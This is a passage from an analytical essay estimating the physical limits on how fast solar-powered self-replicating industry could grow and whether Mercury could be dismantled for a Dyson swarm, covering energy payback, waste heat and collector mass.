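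The last two columns come from two corrections. The first is for factories, because smelters and assembly plants take energy to build as well. Today a smelter spreads that cost over decades of output. In an economy growing at a rate g, the average machine is only 1/g old, so the cost falls on much less output. Binder gives each plant a breakeven time, the time it must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. This is 16 days for an aluminium smelter, 151 for a plant making silicon power switches and 242 for the robots that install everything. He multiplies each breakeven time by the part of the payback time that the step accounts for, and adds up the results. For the 1,000-kilometre design with storage the sum is 154, and the growth rate per day has to satisfy

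g × (10.4 + 154 g) = 1

which gives g ≈ 0.054. The effective payback time rises from 10.4 days to almost 19, and the shortest doubling time from 7 days to 13.

The second correction is for delays. Energy spent on smelting copper returns nothing until the panel field is running, and at this pace even a few days matter. Energy spent L days before the power starts to flow is therefore multiplied by e^(gL). Making and installing the materials takes about two and a half days on average, partly because a field finished at sunset has to wait for morning. Factories take two to five weeks to build and start up, since new furnace linings crack if they heat too quickly. With these delays, the doubling times for the four designs range from 9 to 23 days. If every step in the supply chain also loses up to 12 days in transport and storage, the doubling time is still between about ten days and a month.

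The factory figures are the least certain. Binder had Claude, an AI model, size the plants and estimate how long they would take to build. He checked the sizes against government records, and most plants ranged from as heavy as comparable equipment in today's economy to six times lighter. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's, the doubling time would rise from 13 days to 32.

### What the solar design leaves out

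The design covers the power supply and the factories that build it. It leaves out making robots, computer chips and vehicles, which need much longer supply chains. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but making complex machinery might, and he finds that effect harder to estimate from physics.

In his own model of the American economy, output could double in about seven months with present technology if robots did the work and equipment for human workers were removed. If energy then became free, it would double in five and a half months. To double in two weeks, the industries that make everything else would also have to become about ten times faster.

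Some materials would also run short early. Demand for caesium, which the perovskite layers contain, and for iodine would exceed known reserves before the system reached 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present energy supply. Iodine could be extracted from seawater at a higher price, and Binder expects that other recipes could omit caesium. Tin would run short before 1,000 terawatts, and copper only once panels covered much of the land.

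The technology isn't ready either. Nobody makes these perovskite panels at scale, and the battery's catalyst has run for only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder allows for decades of engineering progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to think AI could shorten those decades of work. In its conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers, which its model converts to more than 300 years of progress at the present rate. It also acknowledges that experiments that must run one after another would slow this down. For example, it takes a year to show that a catalyst lasts a year, unless engineers trust a faster ageing test.

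### Evidence from algae, flies and rats

Living things copy themselves much faster than any of this, and Davidson and Hadshar use them to estimate how fast robots could eventually double. They look for animals with brains, which can act on what they sense. They consider bacteria perhaps too simple a comparison, because the robots would have to be able to build everything else in a modern economy.

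Davidson and Hadshar use animal reproduction to suggest that the number of robots could at best double in days or weeks. In good conditions a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. By their deliberately naive count, two flies become 202 in eight days, so the population doubles roughly every day. A rat population, a more cautious comparison, can double in about six weeks.

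Denain and Ho accept that the flies prove physical things can double this fast, but call the analogy "weak evidence" about machines built by AI, since anyone who dislikes the answer can pick another animal. Doubling times vary widely among organisms, which supports their complaint. Mehta and Kondev (2025) report in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* that the fastest known bacterium doubles in about ten minutes, while some archaea that live on ammonia take between a day and several months. Bacteria deep in the ocean crust take years.

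Mehta and Kondev distinguish organisms with plentiful food, which can grow only as fast as their chemistry runs, from organisms short of energy, which must first gather enough to build a copy. Nearly all the fast-growing organisms are in the first group. Laboratory flies eat sugar and yeast that other organisms made, and *E. coli* doubles in 20 minutes only in a rich broth. A factory that starts with rock and sunlight has no such ready-made supply, so it is closer to the second group, where energy payback time limits growth.

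Algae are the better comparison because they live on sunlight. The fastest microalgae and cyanobacteria double in a couple of hours, so solar-powered growth doesn't have to take months. Binder replies that algae can't generate electricity, maintain a large, stable structure or move energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power an economy. Wiring and storage, which algae do without, account for more than four-fifths of the energy needed to build his 1,000-kilometre system.

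Animals show that certain speeds of replication are possible, but the upper limit has to come from something other than biology. Davidson and Hadshar describe evolution as "a blind search process" that has probably not reached the physical limits of what bodies can do, so a designed machine might replicate faster than the fly.

### How growth could speed itself up

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how quickly the doubling time for robots could fall from a year to much less. They use experience curves, which describe how a product's cost falls as total production grows. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same stock of machines can make twice as many in a year, so the growth rate doubles.

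There is no good data on how quickly robot costs fall as production grows, so the estimate for robots is based on figures from other industries. Costs halve after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production for computer hardware, 1 to 10 for chemicals and 2 to 10 for energy. For the economy as a whole the figure is about 3, but this counts doublings of research spending instead of production. The range chosen for robots is 1 to 5 doublings of production.

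This would greatly shorten the time needed for 44 doublings. The table starts with a doubling time of one year and shows the total time, first with no lower limit on the doubling time, then with a limit of 16 days, as in Binder's solar design.

| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | 44 doublings, no limit | 44 doublings, never faster than 16 days |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 44 years | 44 years |
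| 10 | 14 years | 14 years |
| 5 | 7.7 years | 8.3 years |
| 3 | 4.8 years | 6.0 years |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 3.6 years |

In the row for 3, the first six doublings take about three-quarters of the 4.8 years. Whether the final doubling time is a week or a month matters much less than whether learning continues.

Davidson and Hadshar then ask whether robots would fill the Earth before they could double that quickly. They assume that humanoid robots could use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet and would each draw 100 watts, about as much as a human body. That would power 10^14 robots, a billion times the hundred thousand or so that manufacturers have ever made. Under their middle assumption, a billionfold increase shortens the doubling time a thousandfold, from a year to a few hours. Under their cautious assumption it falls to a few days, and under their aggressive one to less than a second.

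No factory will double in less than a second, so the curve has to fail eventually. One weak point is the starting quantity. Humanoid robots are new, so a billionfold increase lies ahead of them, but the mines, power stations and steelworks they depend on are old and already huge. The 10^16 watts allotted to the robots is only about 500 times the world's present energy supply, or nine doublings. If the rest of industry halves its costs every three doublings, nine doublings would shorten a one-year doubling time to about six weeks. If halving costs takes five doublings, the doubling time would fall to between three and four months. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any type of equipment that improves slowly could hold back everything else.

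Experience curves also measure cost in money, and much of a product's cost is labour, profit and waste, which can keep shrinking for a long time, but the energy needed to make a kilogram of aluminium can't fall by more than about half. Industry in space would have far more chance to learn, with 31 or more doublings after the Earth is full, but the improvements still couldn't come from the chemistry of metals.

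### Molecular manufacturing

Davidson and Hadshar expect that after robots have replaced human workers there will be one more stage, nanotechnology, in which machines on the scale of atoms build larger objects. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson discusses this stage with Will MacAskill under the name atomically precise manufacturing.

Small machines work faster because their parts travel shorter distances. A robot arm one metre long whose hand moves at a metre a second makes about one movement a second. An arm a ten-millionth of that length, moving at the same speed, makes about ten million. Each movement carries a load proportional to the arm's size, so the small arm moves its own weight in material ten million times faster.

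Cells already contain machinery that can make its own equivalent in minutes, while Binder's factories take weeks or months. The ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins, adds up to about 20 amino acids a second. By Mehta and Kondev's figures, the proteins in a ribosome contain about 7,400 links, so it could make a complete set in six minutes. Cells' advantage is speed rather than energy use. Single-celled organisms typically need about 10 megajoules to build a kilogram of dry mass, close to the 13 that industry uses to make a kilogram of steel.

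Molecular manufacturing could therefore remove most of the energy and time that Binder's calculation assigns to factories. If factories took no energy or time to build, the bound on the doubling time of his 1,000-kilometre system with storage would fall from 16 days to about nine, including the delays in making and installing the power system. If every material also took only the thermodynamic minimum energy to make, the bound would fall to just under four days. Binder expects the doubling time of such a system to stay in the range of weeks, because the strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy any battery can hold, and a conductor loses power over distance however precisely it is assembled. If the machines could do all their work where the power is generated, without batteries or transmission, the thickness of the panel would set the limit, and he can't rule out doublings in several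 days.

The growth rate of solar-powered industry is limited by the mass needed to cover a square metre, the energy needed to make each kilogram, and the power each square metre collects. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky, 2024) argues that there can be no universal relationship between how fast a replicator grows and how much heat it must give off. Many people read a bound that the physicist Jeremy England derived in 2013 as such a relationship.

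### Payback near Mercury and in the asteroid belt

The last of those numbers changes a lot in space. An orbiting panel has no night or clouds, and at Mercury's distance from the Sun the light is almost seven times as strong as at Earth's. The next table shows Binder's panel in space, with the same 20% overall efficiency.

| Place | Sunlight (W/m²) | Payback, panel alone | Payback with cables and converter |
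|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny site on Earth | 200 on average | 28 hours | 42 hours |
| In space, at the Earth's distance | 1,360 | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| In space, at Mercury's distance | 9,100 | 37 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| Middle of the asteroid belt | 190 | 30 hours | 33 hours |

On Earth the cables and converter have to carry the noon peak, which is about five times the average. In space the supply is steady, so each watt of average output needs a fifth as much of this equipment, which takes 2.7 hours of output to make. Stronger sunlight doesn't shorten that time, because a panel that delivers more power needs a bigger converter. Moving from Earth's distance from the Sun to Mercury's therefore only halves the payback time. In the asteroid belt sunlight is weak but constant, so a panel there receives about as much energy as one in a desert on Earth.

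Launching the panel and its equipment from Mercury would add about 40 minutes. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors could take 2.7 days to supply the energy for their own launch, because they are much heavier and only a tenth of their power goes into launching. Heavy collectors would still recover their manufacturing energy fairly quickly. If all 3.92 kilograms in each square metre were aluminium, made as efficiently as today, producing it would take about 300 megajoules, which that square metre would generate in 28 hours.

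The time needed to build factories reduces this advantage further. With the Mercury payback time in Binder's equations, and factories that take two or three weeks to build as they do on Earth, the doubling time is four or five days. The same design takes nine days on Earth. Light 45 times stronger than at the desert site makes growth only about twice as fast, because a furnace lining doesn't warm up any sooner in stronger light. In the belt the doubling time would be about the same as on Earth. These figures assume that the factories would work in space, and they leave out the robots and chips.

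Binder's panel couldn't survive at Mercury's distance, however. Facing the Sun, it would absorb about 7,300 watts of heat per square metre. Even if it radiated perfectly from both sides, it would reach about 230 °C, roughly 100 degrees above the melting point of its polyethylene back sheet. Tilting it away from the Sun would cool it, but would also reduce the power output that makes its payback so short.

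## Whether waste heat would prevent it

Waste heat is a harder problem on Mercury than for the panels near it, because an overheating panel can tilt away from the Sun and the machines on Mercury would handle far more power. In the 31-year plan, the collectors beam their power back to Mercury, where a tenth of it launches material into space. That energy leaves with the material, but most of the rest turns into heat on the ground. As thequantummilkman points out, Mercury can lose that heat only by radiating it from its surface. Once the surface is hot enough to ruin the launch machinery, more power would not help launch more material.

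In the rebuilt model of the 31-year plan, only about 0.35% of the swarm is working when the last material leaves, and it delivers some 4.5 × 10^23 watts to Mercury, about a thousandth of the Sun's output. If nine-tenths of that becomes heat, Mercury's surface reaches about 17,600 K. That is three times as hot as the Sun's surface, and no material stays solid near that temperature. If the Sun's whole output turned into heat on Mercury, which the plan does not require, the surface would reach about 97,000 K by thequantummilkman's calculation.

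### The shortest time that heat allows

Suppose that power P reaches the planet and that a share η of it lifts mass. The remaining (1 − η)P becomes heat. A surface of area A at temperature T radiates AσT⁴, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per K⁴), so the surface stays at or below T only if

(1 − η) P ≤ A σ T⁴

Taking the planet apart requires its gravitational binding energy E, which takes a time t = E / (ηP). Putting the largest allowed P into this gives

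t ≥ E (1 − η) / (η A σ T⁴)

For Mercury, E is 1.80 × 10^30 joules and A is 7.5 × 10^13 square metres.

| Surface temperature | Shortest time if half the power lifts mass | Shortest time if a tenth does | Share that must lift mass to finish in 31 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 13,000 years | 120,000 years | 99.8% |
| 2,000 K | 840 years | 7,600 years | 96% |
| 3,000 K | 170 years | 1,500 years | 84% |
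| 4,000 K | 53 years | 470 years | 63% |

Mercury's surface reaches 430 °C (about 700 K) by day, according to *Small and full of extremes*, a page from the German space agency, DLR. A temperature of 1,000 K is only 300 degrees hotter, though ordinary silicon chips fail well below 1,000 K. Most of Mercury's material melts at around 2,000 K and boils at 3,000 K or less. The temperature in the last row is close to the melting point of tantalum hafnium carbide, which is the highest of any material, according to thequantummilkman. A launcher working at that temperature would have to be made almost entirely of this substance, and the planet beneath it would be boiling away.

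thequantummilkman assumes that half the power lifts mass and concludes that the job would take decades to millennia longer than 31 years. The third column uses Armstrong and Sandberg's own tenth, which is probably too harsh. Some of the other nine-tenths goes into breaking chemical bonds, and that energy can leave with the metal. Armstrong and Sandberg also mention a factory in orbit that would turn the launched material into collectors, and its heat would never reach the planet.

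The formula also underestimates the time because the planet shrinks as it is dismantled. A smaller planet has less surface to radiate from, which makes every time in the table two-thirds longer for a body of uniform density. Its gravity also weakens, which offsets the loss of surface, so the machines can launch mass at a constant rate. At 1,000 K, with half the power lifting mass, that rate is about 470 million tonnes a second, and dismantling the whole planet takes 22,000 years.

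Waste heat would limit growth early. In the rebuilt model, if nine-tenths of the power becomes heat, Mercury's surface passes 1,000 K in year 21 and 3,000 K in year 25. By then the machines have launched less than 0.1% of the usable material. After that, the mass launched each year stays constant no matter how many collectors are in orbit.

The heat limit still leaves room for great expansion. If half of those 470 million tonnes a second became collectors of the kind Armstrong and Sandberg describe, each year's launches would add about 6 × 10^21 watts of power, some 300 million times what the world uses now. Growth by that factor takes 28 of the 44 doublings. The heat limit blocks the last 16, or at least stretches them over thousands of years.

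### What 99.8% efficiency would mean

Averaged over the planet, lifting a kilogram takes about 5.5 megajoules. At 99.8% efficiency, each kilogram could leave only 13 kilojoules of heat behind. Grinding hard rock to powder on Earth takes roughly 10 to 20 kilowatt-hours a tonne, or 36 to 72 kilojoules a kilogram. Grinding alone would therefore produce several times this much heat, so the machines would have to launch the rock in lumps.

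The launcher would also have to lose almost no energy. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a coilgun, which accelerates its load with a row of electromagnets, could in theory approach 100% efficiency if it used superconductors, but they assume only 50% for the guns that launch their probes to other galaxies. Superconductors also have to be kept very cold. Pumping one joule of heat from 77 K (the temperature of liquid nitrogen) up to a surface at 1,000 K takes at least another 12 joules, which also become heat.

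The launched rock could carry away waste heat. A kilogram of cold rock that warms by 600 degrees before launch absorbs about 0.3 megajoules, using thequantummilkman's estimate of rock's heat capacity. A launcher near the original surface needs 9 megajoules per kilogram, so if it were 97% efficient and all of its waste heat went into the load, the ground would not warm up. This works only for the outer layers, because deeper rock is already hot when it comes up and can't absorb much. The core also adds heat of its own.

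### Mirrors can't deliver the power, but beams can

Another objection is that sunlight can deliver only a limited amount of power to Mercury. Lenses and mirrors can make the Sun fill more of the sky above a patch of ground, but they can't make it brighter. At best the Sun fills the whole sky, and each square metre of ground then receives what a square metre of the Sun's surface gives off, about 63 million watts. Sunlight can't make the ground hotter than the Sun's surface, roughly 5,800 K. If it could, heat would flow from a colder body to a hotter one without any work, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

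For Mercury the ceiling is

63 × 10^6 W/m² × 7.5 × 10^13 m² ≈ 5 × 10^21 W

One critic, in an online discussion of the paper, estimated that mirrors could deliver at most 10^15 watts to Mercury. That is too low, because the critic took the Sun's radius to be half a million times Mercury's, when it is 285 times. But even the correct limit is about a hundred times below the power that the 31-year schedule delivers at its end, so the objection would be decisive if the plan were to point mirrors at the planet.

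Sandberg replied in the same discussion that it isn't. As he remembered the paper, the collectors turn sunlight into electricity and beam it as microwaves to Mercury, where antennas turn it back into electricity. The paper mentions large mirrors, but they concentrate sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells in orbit. Sandberg accepted that each conversion loses energy, though not by orders of magnitude.

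Electricity can heat a target to any temperature, which is how fusion experiments reach 100 million degrees. The second law of thermodynamics only requires that total entropy, roughly the disorder that comes with heat, doesn't fall. The collectors meet that condition by radiating waste heat. At Mercury's distance, a collector that passes on a third of the sunlight's energy and radiates the rest from both faces would settle at about 480 K. The radiated heat would carry away about eight times as much entropy as the sunlight brought in.

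Getting past the focusing limit would not remove waste heat on the ground. Sandberg agreed that getting rid of this heat is a problem that could slow very concentrated mining, and he saw this as a reason to work at many places in the asteroid belt instead. The receivers would also produce waste heat. Laboratory antennas have converted about 90% of a microwave beam into direct current. Even with no losses after that step, dismantling Mercury at a surface temperature of 1,000 K would take 1,500 years. thequantummilkman suspects that the receivers would be the hottest machines on the planet.

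The focusing limit does rule out one of thequantummilkman's own ideas, which is to stop protecting the surface and boil Mercury away with sunlight from mirrors. Mercury's escape velocity is about 4.3 kilometres a second. At 97,000 K the average iron atom moves at 6 kilometres a second and would escape. But mirrors can't heat anything beyond 5,800 K, where iron atoms average about 1.5 kilometres a second and silicon atoms about 2.1, so only the fastest atoms would escape.

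Beams could do better. The atoms' speed rises only as the eighth root of power, so even 1/256 of the Sun's output would give silicon atoms an average speed close to escape velocity. But that much power is still three times what would be available at the end of the 31-year schedule. The vapour would also spread along Mercury's orbit and have to be collected.

### Moving the heat somewhere else

The simplest change is to refine the rock in orbit. Machines on the ground would dig it up and launch it, and every furnace would be in space with its own radiators. If this raised the share of power used to lift mass from 10% to 50%, the time needed at 1,000 K would fall from 120,000 years to 13,000, which is still too long.

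Mercury is far too small to store the waste heat in its interior, as some people have suggested doing. Warming the whole planet by one degree takes about 1.7 × 10^26 joules. If half the power lifts mass, the waste heat equals the planet's gravitational binding energy, which is enough to warm it by nearly 11,000 degrees. This total is the same however fast the planet is dismantled. The heat also wouldn't reach the interior in time, since it travels only about 45 metres into solid rock in 31 years.

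Radiators held above the surface do better. If they ran at 1,000 K and half the power went to lifting mass, they would need a total area about 430 times Mercury's surface area to finish in 31 years. That is the area of a sphere about 51,000 kilometres in radius. It is less than a millionth of the area of the finished swarm, so the radiators would use very little of the planet's material.

The difficulty is carrying the heat up to them. If each kilogram of coolant gives up half a megajoule per trip, 11 kilograms must go up and come back down for every kilogram of rock launched. The pipes also need support, and thequantummilkman suggests orbital rings, which are bands of material that circle the planet fast enough to hold up platforms hovering above the ground. Orion's Arm, a shared science-fiction setting, similarly puts its mass drivers on a shell or on orbital loops above the planet. Its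 figure for taking apart an Earth-sized planet with the Sun's whole output is 22 days. If two-thirds of that power became heat on the Earth's surface, the ground would reach about 54,000 K, so the 22-day figure holds only if the heat goes somewhere else.

Known physics allows raised radiators, but nobody has built anything like an orbital ring. The first one on Mercury would have to be built before the surface became too hot to work on.

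### Blasting and collisions

With explosives, machinery doesn't have to survive the heat. thequantummilkman considers shaped antimatter charges that blast rock off the surface all at once. The ground may melt, but no equipment is there when it does. The ground cools quickly at first because the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, and machines return for the next blast once it has cooled enough.

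Averaged over many blasts, though, the surface still has to radiate all the heat. Even if it stayed at 3,000 K throughout and half the energy of each blast went into lifting rock, the work would take at least 170 years. In practice it would take longer, because the ground would be cooler much of the time and an explosion would probably waste more than half its energy.

A single blast that destroyed the whole planet would escape the limit, because the debris would have far more surface than the planet did and no launcher would have to keep working. *Xenology* (Freitas 1979), a book about extraterrestrial civilisations, calls this method "explosive disruption" and gives an antimatter asteroid six kilometres wide as one possible charge. Supplying Mercury's binding energy would take 10 billion tonnes of antimatter reacting with an equal mass of ordinary matter, with no losses. Making that much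 antimatter would take at least 79 minutes of the Sun's entire output, and in practice vastly more. A civilisation with enough power to make it would already have most of the swarm it wanted Mercury's material for.

Another proposal is to crash Ceres, the largest asteroid, into Mercury. On a fuel-efficient path from the asteroid belt, it would arrive at about 16 kilometres a second and release about 1.3 × 10^29 joules, or 7% of Mercury's binding energy. If a tenth of this energy went into throwing material clear of Mercury, the collision would free about 1.4 × 10^21 kilograms. That is only about 1.5 times the mass of Ceres, so it would be easier to dismantle Ceres instead.

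### Spinning the planet apart

Dyson's method of taking a planet apart puts energy into the motion of the whole planet, so in principle much less of that energy becomes heat. He described it in *The Search for Extraterrestrial Technology*, which daviddarling.info lists as a chapter in a 1966 volume honouring the physicist Hans Bethe. In the Web of Stories interview, he credited the idea to the novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon.

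Armagh Planetarium's *Whatever happened to Dyson spheres* summarises the 1966 scheme for making a planet like Jupiter spin faster. Engineers lay metal grids on the planet, and huge solar-powered satellites apply magnetic fields to them. In Freitas's more detailed account, windings along the lines of latitude carry currents on the order of microamperes per square centimetre, which produce a magnetic field around the planet. A steady stream of generators with an opposing field passes overhead, and each one gives up some of its orbital momentum to make the planet spin slightly faster.

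Freitas quotes Dyson as expecting the Earth's equator to be ready to lift off once the planet rotates about once every 100 minutes. Freitas gives the energy needed as 4 × 10^30 joules, which looks ten times too low, because a body with the Earth's mass and structure has about 4 × 10^31 joules of rotational energy at that speed.

For material to come off its equator into a disc around the planet, Mercury would have to turn once every 85 minutes or so, with the equator moving at 3 kilometres a second. Spinning it up to this speed takes about 5 × 10^29 joules, nearly 30% of its binding energy. The material needs another 4.5 megajoules per kilogram to escape, but collectors and engines can supply that in orbit, away from the planet.

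The largest generators on Earth lose 1 or 2% of the power they handle. If 1% of the power used to spin up the planet were lost as heat, all of it on the planet, the surface could radiate that heat in about 40 years at 1,000 K. At the same temperature, mass drivers that were also 99% efficient would need at least 136 years to take the planet apart. Dyson's method therefore comes close to the 31-year figure, especially if most of the losses happen in the orbiting generators. But the planet would flatten as it sped up, and friction inside it would release heat that couldn't get out. Freitas doesn't estimate how much. The machines would also have to keep adding spin long after the equator started to lift off.

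Sunlight is a much worse way to spin a planet. thequantummilkman calculates that shining the Sun's whole output on one edge of Mercury would take 11 years to bring the equator to escape velocity. Light carries very little momentum for its energy, so less than a hundred-thousandth of the energy would become rotation. Even if mirrors on the surface reflected 99.9% of the light, the remaining 0.1% would heat the planet to 17,000 K.

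### Catching rock from orbit

In thequantummilkman's "sky scoop", machines on the ground throw rock only a few hundred metres up. A heavy metal satellite in a long, nearly open orbit sweeps down past the surface, closes around the rock and carries it into space. This slows the satellite slightly and heats it. About half of the total energy goes into moving the rock, as in the second column of the table, but nearly all the waste heat is in the satellite, which can radiate it far from Mercury.

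Throwing a kilogram 500 metres up on Mercury takes less than two kilojoules, about 5,000 times less than launching it fast enough to escape the planet. If the throwers lost as much energy to heat as they put into the material, and nothing else on the ground gave off heat, Mercury could lose all its mass in 31 years with an average surface temperature of about 650 K. That is cooler than the surface gets in the afternoon today. Digging would add heat, and in solid rock it might well add more than the throwing.

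The satellites would have to be heavy, though, because hitting rock at 4.3 kilometres a second releases about 9 megajoules per kilogram, roughly enough to vaporise it. If a satellite weighed 100 times as much as its load, each catch would warm it by about 180 degrees. Removing Mercury's 3.3 × 10^23 kilograms in 31 years would mean catching about 3 × 10^16 tonnes of rock a day. If each satellite made one catch a day, the fleet would have to weigh about 1% of Mercury, and it would need pushing back up to speed after every pass. Any rock the scoops missed would fall back to the ground near the launch sites.

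Freitas reports that J. H. Fremlin and Anthony Michaelis proposed a similar idea for gas giants. Fusion-powered scoops would dip into Jupiter's atmosphere, collect hydrogen, fuse some of it and use the energy to push the product out to a construction site. Moving all of Jupiter to Earth's orbit this way would take about 10^36 joules.

### Smaller bodies

The binding energy of a planet rises much faster with size than its surface area does. For a given density, the shortest time that heat allows grows with the cube of the radius:

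t ∝ E / A ∝ ρ² R³

where ρ is the density and R the radius. Jupiter, which Dyson chose in 1960, would take about 18 million years at 1,000 K with half the power lifting mass. Ceres would take 15 years. For an asteroid 200 kilometres across, the time is under eight years even at 400 K, which is cool enough for fairly ordinary machinery.

Lifting material off such an asteroid takes only a few kilojoules per kilogram, so refining would produce nearly all the heat. But the refineries can float beside the asteroid with their own radiators, and unlike a planet's surface, the radiator area can double whenever the industry doubles.

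The asteroid belt gets about 50 times less sunlight than Mercury, but launch energy per kilogram falls with the square of a body's radius. An asteroid therefore doesn't need a radius a hundred times smaller than Mercury's to make up for the weaker light, as thequantummilkman estimates. Ceres has about a fifth of Mercury's radius and a lower density, so leaving it takes about 70 times less energy per kilogram, which is more than enough.

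thequantummilkman suggests starting in the belt, or moving there once Mercury can't take any more power. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also favours other routes. It describes a reconstruction of Armstrong and Sandberg's model with asteroids as the source, refining costs included and different construction times, and judges the dismantling of Mercury unlikely. The model itself is unpublished, so nobody else can check its results.

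Mining the asteroid belt instead would solve the heat problem, but the belt's total mass is only about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, less than 1% of Mercury's. It could supply a full swarm only if the collectors were far lighter than 3.92 kilograms per square metre.

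## How much matter the collectors need and where it could come from

Spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the whole asteroid belt would come to about 57 grams per square metre. Armstrong and Sandberg's 3.92 kilograms is only what half of Mercury would provide, and most of the surface they picture is film a thousandth of a millimetre thick. In iron, a square metre of such film weighs

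7,870 kg/m³ × 10^-6 m ≈ 0.0079 kg

or about 8 grams, and the full sphere takes

0.0079 kg/m² × 4.21 × 10^22 m² ≈ 3.3 × 10^20 kg

A swarm made only of film would need a thousandth of Mercury's mass, or about a third of Ceres's, so building it would not require dismantling a planet.

The total waste heat falls by the same factor. At 1,000 K, with half the power used to lift mass, lifting the film's material off Mercury would take 22 years, compared with 22,000 years for the whole planet.

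Iron is a poor choice on Mercury, though. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, by Jack Smith, then a physics undergraduate at Edinburgh, gives the crust as about 35 kilometres thick and 1% iron by weight. If the crust is as dense as ordinary crustal rock (2,900 kg/m³), all of it holds only a quarter of the iron the film needs. Aluminium makes up 7% of the crust, and an aluminium film of the same thickness weighs 2.7 grams per square metre. Machines could get enough aluminium by processing the top 7.6 kilometres of the crust. Launching the metal would take about 8 years at 1,000 K, or 33 years if the smelters stood on the ground and wasted as much energy as the best ones on Earth.

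### What a working collector weighs

Film catches light but doesn't turn it into power, a distinction that popular accounts tend to blur. Kurzgesagt's *Dyson Sphere*, the source list for an animated video, describes mirrors "made of little more than polished metal foil" but gives their total mass as a hundred quintillion tonnes, about 30% of Mercury's. Spread over the sphere it assumes, that is 2.7 kilograms per square metre, the same as an aluminium plate one millimetre thick. Kitchen foil is about sixty times thinner, and a swarm made of it would weigh less than the asteroid belt.

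The next table compares film with heavier collectors, all at Mercury's distance from the Sun. The last column assumes that the material comes from Mercury and that none of the waste is launched.

| Collector | Mass per m² | Whole swarm | Share of Mercury | Time to launch at 1,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron film, 0.001 mm | 8 g | 3.3 × 10^20 kg | 0.1% | 22 years |
| Binder's plastic solar panel, without cables | 100 g | 4.2 × 10^21 kg | 1.3% | 280 years |
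| Smith's mirror satellite | 920 g | 3.9 × 10^22 kg | 12% | 2,600 years |
| Armstrong and Sandberg's allowance | 3.92 kg | 1.65 × 10^23 kg | 50% | 11,000 years |

For the launch to finish within 31 years, the collectors can weigh no more than about 11 grams per square metre, which leaves 3 grams for everything except the iron film. Struts as heavy as the film would stretch the launch to 44 years.

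If mirrors concentrate the light onto heat engines, the radiators weigh more than the mirror film. Engines that turn a third of the light into power leave about 6,000 watts of waste heat for each square metre of mirror. A radiator at 600 K sheds 14,700 watts per square metre from its two faces, so each square metre of mirror needs 0.4 square metres of radiator. If radiators weigh a kilogram per square metre, that is 400 grams, fifty times the weight of the film. Solar cells spread over the whole collector need no separate radiators because the sheet itself radiates the waste heat.

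The mass of the equipment that converts the power and beams it away is harder to reduce. A third of the Sun's output is 1.3 × 10^26 watts. If each kilogram of equipment handles a kilowatt, the equipment weighs 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms, two-fifths of Mercury, and the film adds little to the total. At ten kilowatts per kilogram, it weighs about a sixth as much as the Moon. The asteroid belt would supply enough material only if each kilogram handled more than 50 kilowatts. Moving the swarm closer to the Sun reduces the area of film needed but not the mass of this equipment, since the power is the same at any distance.

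A thousandth of Mercury's mass is therefore a lower limit, enough only for bare film in orbit. A collector that does useful work probably weighs hundreds of grams per square metre, unless its power is used where it is collected and its electronics become extremely light. Building collectors that heavy would still leave most of Mercury in place, but it would take much more material than an asteroid contains.

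### Sheets that sunlight can hold up

Light pushes on whatever it strikes. On a sheet that is light enough, the push equals the Sun's gravity, and the sheet can hang in place without orbiting. Such a sheet is called a statite. Sunlight and gravity both weaken with the square of distance, so the mass limit is the same everywhere except very near the Sun. For a perfect mirror, McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, gives it as

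σ* = L / (2πGMc)

where L is the star's power output, M its mass, G the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. For the Sun this is 1.5 grams per square metre. A black sheet gets only half the push, because it absorbs the light instead of throwing it back, so its limit is 0.77 grams. A complete swarm of black statites at the Earth's distance from the Sun would weigh about 2 × 10^20 kilograms, less than a quarter of Ceres.

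A statite, which hovers on the pressure of sunlight, can have a mass of at most about 0.77 grams per square metre, including everything it carries. An aluminium sheet that light is less than 0.0003 millimetres thick. At Mercury's distance, each square metre would have to convert some 3,000 watts, or about four megawatts per kilogram. Statites might serve as mirrors, but they seem nearly hopeless as power stations so near the Sun.

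Static sheets also drift. Because the Sun is a disc and not a point, light from its edges strikes a nearby sheet at a slant and pushes slightly less than the inverse-square law predicts. This shortfall shrinks with distance, so if a sheet moves outwards, the push from sunlight weakens less than gravity does and drives the sheet further out. McInnes finds that static swarms are unstable for this kind of reason, but that a dense enough cloud of reflectors could in principle stabilise itself.

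The Sun is also slowly brightening. Lacki (2025) estimates in *Ground to Dust* that, without correction, this would make all statites drift out of the solar system within about 100,000 years. Tilting the sheets would prevent the drift but require constant steering.

### Mercury, the Moon, Ceres or Mars

| Source | Escape speed | Sunlight (W/m²) | Surface material | Journey from Earth | Total mass, spread over the swarm |
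|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 4.3 km/s | 9,100 | 29% silicon, 10% magnesium, 7% aluminium, 1% iron | 7 to 8 years | 7.8 kg/m² |
| Moon | 2.4 km/s | 1,360 | about 20% silicon, 7–14% aluminium, 5–15% iron | 3 days | 1.7 kg/m² |
| Ceres | 0.5 km/s | 180 | clay-like rock, salts, water ice | 7.5 years | 22 g/m² |
| Mars | 5.0 km/s | 590 | 23% silicon, 14% iron, 6% aluminium, 5% magnesium | 7 months | 15 kg/m² |

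The journey times come from real missions and depend on how much fuel a mission carries. Smith cites the BepiColombo probe, which left for Mercury in 2018 and was due to enter orbit in December 2025 after nine planetary flybys. Thruster problems later delayed the planned arrival to November 2026. Dawn took seven and a half years to reach Ceres, including more than a year at the asteroid Vesta.

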